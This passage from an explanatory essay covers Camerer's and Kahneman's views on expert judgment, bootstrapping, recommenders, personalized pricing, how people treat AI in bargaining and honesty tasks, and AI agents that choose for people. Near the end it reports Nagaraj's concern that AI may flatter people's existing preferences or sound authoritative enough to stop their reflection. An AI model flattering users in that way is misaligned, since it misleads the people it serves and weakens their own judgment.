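The limit on the experts' accuracy exists because the average of their ratings cannot have a correlation above 1 with anything. If *r* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the limit falls from 0.95 to 0.77, which is still far above the accuracy of the experts in Dawes's studies of students and patients, so the limit rarely matters in practice. The bad rules cause the harm. Disagreement is a symptom of them that an employer or a college can measure without waiting for outcomes. The mechanism is plausible, but Camerer supports it with this invented case rather than data on how real admissions directors revise their rules.

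### Kahneman's objection

Kahneman did "not fully agree" with the comparison between people and algorithms. He granted that one could model some human overconfidence as overfitting, but thought the processes behind it are "quite different" from those in software. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called a formula "paramorphic" if it reproduces a judge's answers without implying that the judge does any such calculation. Kahneman could accept Camerer's idea as a paramorphic model. But Camerer's printed hypothesis is that overconfidence *results from* a failure to weed out predictors, which is a stronger claim.

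Kahneman didn't say in his comment what the human processes are, but his other work suggests an answer. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, describe his main subject as intuitive judgment, in which thoughts come to mind without deliberate reasoning. When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. In one experiment, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Many judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. The added detail fits Linda, but it can't make the description more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

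Oskamp's readers may have done something similar. When asked how many answers they had right, they could have reported how well they felt they knew the person, and that feeling would grow with every page they read. This explanation doesn't require a training set, so it fits the experiment more easily than overfitting does. It explains less about the admissions directors, whose mistake is in how they learn from a series of cases.

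Kahneman also offered a rival diagnosis, that most human errors are "better viewed as random noise" than as bias, since people shown the same case twice give different answers. His evidence was *judgmental bootstrapping*, in which a researcher regresses an expert's past judgments on the facts the expert saw, then replaces the expert with the resulting formula. This discards the part of each judgment that the formula doesn't predict. The formula is fitted without outcome data, so it contains no information about outcomes beyond what was in the expert's judgments. Yet it usually predicts better than the expert. In Armstrong's review, *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, the formula was more accurate in eight of eleven comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, showed mathematically that bootstrapping should help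 "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions.

Kahneman inferred that experts are held back by their inconsistency, but Dawes had already found a problem with that inference. If the formula works because it applies the expert's knowledge consistently, the expert's weights should predict better than random ones. Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five studies, fixing only whether each feature should count for or against. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the true outcome.

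| What was predicted | Judges | Formula fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

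As Kahneman said, the formula fitted to the judges predicted better than the judges did in all five studies. But random weights did better than that formula in three of the studies, and equal weights did better in all five. Poor weights are a systematic error, so applying them consistently does not correct them. For the Oregon faculty ratings, making the committee consistent raised the correlation by 0.06, and replacing its weights with equal ones raised it by another 0.23. Consistency brought the larger gain only among the Illinois students.

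### What the formula throws away

The part of a judgment that the formula discards can contain noise, real knowledge that the formula missed, and stable but worthless beliefs, such as a distrust of drummers. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, points out that these formulas ignore interactions, in which one feature changes the meaning of another. An expert who overfits by inventing interactions would therefore lose to the formula even if their judgments contained no noise. So the success of bootstrapping doesn't favor Kahneman's explanation over Camerer's.

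Having experts judge the same cases twice can separate noise from the other two, because only noise changes the second time. In his dissertation, Camerer analyzed the few studies that had done this and found that about 40 percent of the discarded variance was noise and 60 percent was stable. His slides, which also cite the dissertation, put the stable part at only about a third, and the difference matters for Kahneman's argument. Suppose the formula's predictions correlate 0.8 with the expert's judgments. The discarded part is then 36 percent of the variance in the judgments. If 40 percent of that part is noise, about 14 percent of the total variance is random, and removing it would raise the expert's correlation with the outcome from 0.37 to 0.40. If two-thirds is noise, the correlation would rise to 0.42. Both gains are worth having, but they are too small to make noise the main obstacle.

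Whether the stable part is knowledge or overfitting depends on whether it predicts anything. Write *R* for the correlation between the expert's judgments and the formula's, *m* for the formula's correlation with the outcome, and *e* for the correlation between the discarded part and the outcome. The expert's own correlation with the outcome is

R·m + √(1 − R²)·e

The formula therefore beats the expert only if *e* is smaller than

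m · √((1 − R) / (1 + R))

At *R* = 0.8, the square root is one third. If the formula correlates 0.45 with the outcome, the expert predicts better than the formula whenever the discarded part correlates more than 0.15 with the outcome.

Some experts meet that standard. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied managers in five business forecasting situations, including product sales and coupon redemption rates. Camerer reports that the part of the managers' forecasts that a model could not reproduce had a correlation of about 0.30 with actual outcomes. Combining the manager's forecast with the statistical model's was more accurate than using either alone in all five situations, and on average explained nine percentage points more of the variation than the better of the two. The managers knew something that the database did not contain, so the extra features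 they used were not all overfitting.

Economic forecasters are a similar case. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares forecasts that economists had adjusted by judgment with the same models' unadjusted forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, but they tended to be too large, and smaller changes in the same direction would have improved accuracy more. Ridge regression makes a similar correction to a formula by shrinking its weights.

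## Will AI correct people's limits or exploit them, and how do people treat it?

In his third proposal, Camerer calls the AI that firms use a "bionic patch, or malware" for human limits. He gives film recommendations as his example of help and prices tailored to individual customers as his example of harm.

### Help with choosing

A recommender system predicts how much a person will like something new from the earlier choices and ratings of that person and many others. Camerer thinks people often have no ranking of their options, unlike the people in textbook theory, who already know how they rank every option and so need little help from recommenders. Nobody can remember or look through thousands of films, and people form a preference about an unfamiliar film only once it comes to their attention. He calls recommenders a "behavioral prosthetic" for these limits.

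Camerer's evidence comes from Netflix, where Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt reported in 2016 that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing. In that time the member looks at 10 to 20 titles, perhaps three of them in detail, so the system has one or two screens to offer something appealing. Netflix also wants members to understand why a film might interest them. Camerer sees a question here for psychologists about how people learn from a recommender's successes and errors and when they come to trust it.

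The Netflix figures show how little attention people give to a choice, but not whether they are later glad they watched what they chose. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues point out that a standard recommender offers what similar people chose, which assumes that those people chose well apart from random error. Someone who regularly stays up too late watching thrillers will get more thrillers. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues found a similar problem on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking algorithm picked for them to those in a chronological feed.

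### A price for each customer

Personalized pricing means charging each customer a price based on a prediction of what they would pay. Camerer conjectures that it will harm consumers overall in many industries. He expects it to hurt people who buy out of habit or don't shop cleverly, while savvy buyers save money by making it look as if they would pay little.

A small example shows when he would be right. Suppose a shop has ten regulars who would pay $10 for an item and ten casual customers who would pay $6, and the item costs the shop nothing. The best single price is $6, which brings in $120 and leaves each regular $4 better off. If the shop can tell the groups apart, it charges regulars $10 and casual customers $6, earns $160, and the regulars lose that $4 benefit. But if the regulars would pay $14, the best single price is $14 and the casual customers buy nothing. Regulars then pay the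 same under personalized pricing, and the casual customers gain if their price is even slightly below $6.

In this second case, a regular who passes for a casual customer saves $8, but this works only while few people do it. Once eight of the ten regulars do, the shop earns more by charging everyone who looks like a casual customer $14 (8 sales, $112) than $6 (18 sales, $108), which prices out the real casual customers again.

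Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices on the business customers of ZipRecruiter, an online hiring service, in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). Personalization raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price. Customers lost overall, as Camerer guessed, but more than 60 percent of them gained. They didn't have to outwit the algorithm, because it offered them lower prices when it predicted they would pay less. One firm's business customers are weak evidence about shoppers in general, but the result suggests that being a savvy buyer matters less than Camerer supposed.

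Camerer also guesses that people will accept large price differences if the product differs slightly or the firm can explain why the difference is fair, for instance by saying that higher prices subsidize people who can't afford them. He recalls Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler joking that a restaurant could charge more on Saturday nights if it hired a mariachi band, even if most diners disliked mariachi. The guess extends a 1986 survey by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. In one case, which resembles personalized pricing, a landlord raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned after learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move. About nine in ten respondents called this unfair. Their answers fit Camerer's guess, since the landlord had no higher costs to justify the increase, but they don't show that a good explanation would have changed people's minds.

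In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that firms selling pricing tools could use details as fine as a shopper's mouse movements. Similar cursor records predicted failed bargains in Camerer's own experiment. A New York law passed the same year requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set the price. The notice gives no reason for the price, so if Camerer is right about fairness, it should make such prices harder to defend unless the seller adds an explanation.

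### Bargaining with a machine

Camerer writes that understanding these effects will require new knowledge about attention, perceived fairness and how people form preferences. He names people's reactions to algorithms as a subject for research but offers little evidence about them. He returned to the subject with his Caltech colleague Henning in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (2026), which lists findings that people dislike bargaining with AI, cheat more often when reporting to a computer, feel less guilty about exploiting AI, and underreport how much they use it.

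In a 2022 experiment by Alexander Erlei and colleagues, people chose whether to bargain with another person or with an AI system acting on a person's behalf. Most chose the person. Even those who expected to earn more from the AI usually avoided it.

People also give worse terms to an AI they can't avoid. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, which lost monetary value the longer they took. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The researchers labeled some players "Human" and others "AI", though all were people, and each player saw only the opponents' labels. In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round and the others £0.88, a gap of about 18 percent.

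Exclusion explained only 29 percent of the gap. The rest came from smaller payoffs in agreements that included the "AI" player. This difference began with the opening offers, where a player labeled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. Players didn't know their own labels, so the gap can't have arisen because "AI" players bargained differently.

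Godazgar and colleagues told some participants that the AI acted independently and others that it might be deciding on behalf of a person. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between the two cases. Someone who sends an AI to bargain may therefore get less than if they bargained in person, unless the AI bargains well enough to make up for it.

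*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Participants offered less when they knew AI would answer for the other person, and they said they cared less about equality in that case. When they didn't know whether they faced a person or AI, they behaved much as they did toward people. But people don't seem to consider all harsh treatment more acceptable when AI is involved. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,658 people, participants found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person.

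### Cheating and guilt

Judging by its title, the reference Henning and Camerer give for cheating is about people who give up money to teach AI to be fair. More direct evidence comes from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018). The researchers asked people at home to toss a coin ten times and report the results, and paid them about $2 for each winning toss. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest people would win half their tosses on average, so the researchers could estimate cheating in a group from how far its reported wins exceeded half.

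People who reported to an experimenter by voice call claimed to have won about 54 percent of their tosses, while those who filled in an online form claimed about 62 percent. If nobody reported a win as a loss, callers reported 7.6 percent of their losing tosses as wins, and form users 23.4 percent. Typing instead of speaking made little difference, since people who reported to the experimenter by text chat claimed 56 percent. Hearing a human voice also made little difference. People who spoke to an automated system that played the experimenters' recorded voices claimed 60 percent, almost as many as the form users.

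Maréchal and colleagues think that people worry less about how they look when no person is present. Reports of eight or more wins, which look suspicious, were almost three times as common with a machine as with a person, while reports of six or seven were about equally common. In a second experiment, people who had claimed more wins in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form over the call. The data date from 2013 and 2014, and the machines were a web page and a recording, so the results are more about the absence of a person than the presence of AI. They also suggest that for Camerer's savvy buyers, misleading a pricing algorithm should feel easier than lying to a shopkeeper, and that the people most willing to do it may seek out the algorithm.

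Guilt about exploiting AI varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each played one of two games once, with either a person or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could end play with 30 points each or trust the second player to choose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for the first player. The researchers predicted that people in both countries would exploit AI more than they exploited people. Americans did cooperate less with AI, and they felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. The third finding in Henning and Camerer's list therefore holds for Americans but not for people everywhere.

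### What people expect of a language model

People may also treat an AI differently because they expect it to think differently. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players expect the others to reason without limit, they all choose zero. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts higher numbers because its players reason only a few steps.

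The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Three students chose zero against people, and 11 chose zero against the models. Six of those 11 said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize, although cooperating doesn't increase the prize in this game.

Both models actually chose 50, the average of random play. The students' overestimate did not hurt their chances of winning, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. The result is also tentative because all the students played against people first, so some may have understood the game better by the time they played the models. The difference in averages shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant when Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the human version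 was the very first task. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

### Kahneman on robots and the limits of AI

Kahneman expected people to respond to machines with strong feelings. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had told the conference that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people, which Kahneman thought was "probably wrong". Expressive faces, especially baby-shaped ones, easily move people, and robots can have them. He imagined that many old people would rather be cared for by a friendly robot with a name and a personality than by their own children.

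The experiments on cheating and guilt, which seem to count against Camerer, mostly used machines without a face. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarizes research in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar that signaled awareness of the situation than they did alone, even when it could not intervene. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that Camerer co-wrote, cites evidence that heavy users of AI become more emotionally dependent on it and socialize less. It adds that some people may confide in AI because they expect less judgment from it, which is also a likely reason they lie to it more readily. People may well grow attached to a machine without feeling they owe it honesty or a fair share.

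Kahneman also saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do. He said the brain is a computer "made of meat" with no magic in it, and deep learning had taken off only eight years earlier. When a novelist planning a love triangle between two people and a robot asked him how the robot would differ from the people, he answered that it would reason better about statistics, have more emotional intelligence and be wiser, because it would take a broader view. He gave no date for any of this, but his argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that only people can have some ability.

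The 2026 agenda, *AI Behavioral Science*, treats AI's effects on people as something to measure case by case. It has three themes: using behavioral science to assess AI, using AI to study people, and studying the two together. Under the third theme, the same system may help or harm people depending on its role, such as tutor or manager, and on who makes the final decision. For example, people who wrote a first draft before asking a language model to revise it felt more capable and independent than those who let the model write first. The agenda also restates Camerer's idea about overfitting more cautiously, calling it "likely" that people, unlike well-designed algorithms, fail to guard against it when they judge how several variables interact.

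### Programs that choose for a person

Kahneman's most practical suggestion was a program that observes a person's choices and then makes better ones for them, because it is free of noise. He was extending the evidence on judgmental bootstrapping, in which experts' predictions can be checked against outcomes. But a program that learns only from someone's choices has no separate record of what would have been good for them.

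Suppose someone should save 10 percent of their salary but, when asked on three different days, chooses 2, 4 and 6 percent. A program that learns the average will choose 4 percent every time. This reduces the average squared error only from 38.7 to 36, because almost all of the error comes from saving too little rather than from inconsistency. A language model may not even remove the inconsistency. *AI Behavioral Science* points out that a single answer can be one random draw from many possible answers, and that rewording the question can change it.

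Ludwig and colleagues put the general problem in a formula. Write *D* for the choice a person makes and *D\** for the choice the person would make after thinking carefully about all the information available at the time. The error is

ε = D − D\*

Economists who trust people's choices assume ε is close to zero. Those who favor nudges, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, assume nearly everyone errs in the same direction. Recommenders and Kahneman's program rely on the assumption that errors average out to zero once the system knows enough about the person. Ludwig and colleagues reject all three assumptions and want algorithms to help each person get closer to *D\**. They call this state "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls.

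Ludwig and colleagues model their proposal on Save More Tomorrow, a program in which a consultant discussed retirement saving with workers. Of the 315 workers approached, 286 wanted the advice. Among those who met the consultant, 28 percent raised their saving at once, 56 percent chose to start with their next pay raise, and 16 percent declined any increase. A single default would have treated them all alike. Ludwig and colleagues argue that an algorithm could hold such conversations with everyone, predict risks such as job loss, and warn people about common reasoning errors.

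Ludwig and colleagues also propose algorithms as "adaptive armor" against firms. When they gave a language model two confusing credit card offers, it produced a plain summary that made the late fees easy to see. Regulators have to rewrite a disclosure rule each time firms find a new way to hide a fee, but a model can summarize whatever the firm writes next. This could protect the inattentive buyers Camerer worried about. So far it is only a demonstration, because the researchers didn't test whether people who read the summary chose better cards.

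Testing that would require a way to recognize *D\**. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users new information or a different framing. If the users' choices stay the same, they may have reached reflective equilibrium, but a stubborn person's choices would also stay the same. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, objects that a person may reflect on a choice today, keep it, and still regret it at seventy. He adds that AI may flatter people's existing preferences, or sound so authoritative that they stop reflecting. He also argues that people value a decision more when they feel it is their own.

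Nagaraj also tested the idea on two AI agents acting as car buyers, one of which he had biased toward a luxury car that did not suit its values. General advice to be practical did not change that agent's choice, but a reminder to consider its own values did. The reminder went only to an agent that had picked the luxury car, so the test depended on knowing in advance which choice was wrong, and an adviser to real people would not know that.

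Programs that act for people are already on sale. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that their users connect, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). An agent like this could compare prices and read the fine print for people who never do. If it has to bargain with people who know it is an AI, they could treat it the way Godazgar and colleagues observed. And if it learns what to buy from past purchases alone, it will repeat the mistakes in them. Asking the user to reconsider would catch some of those mistakes but take more of the user's time, and Ludwig and colleagues leave that tradeoff to the designer.
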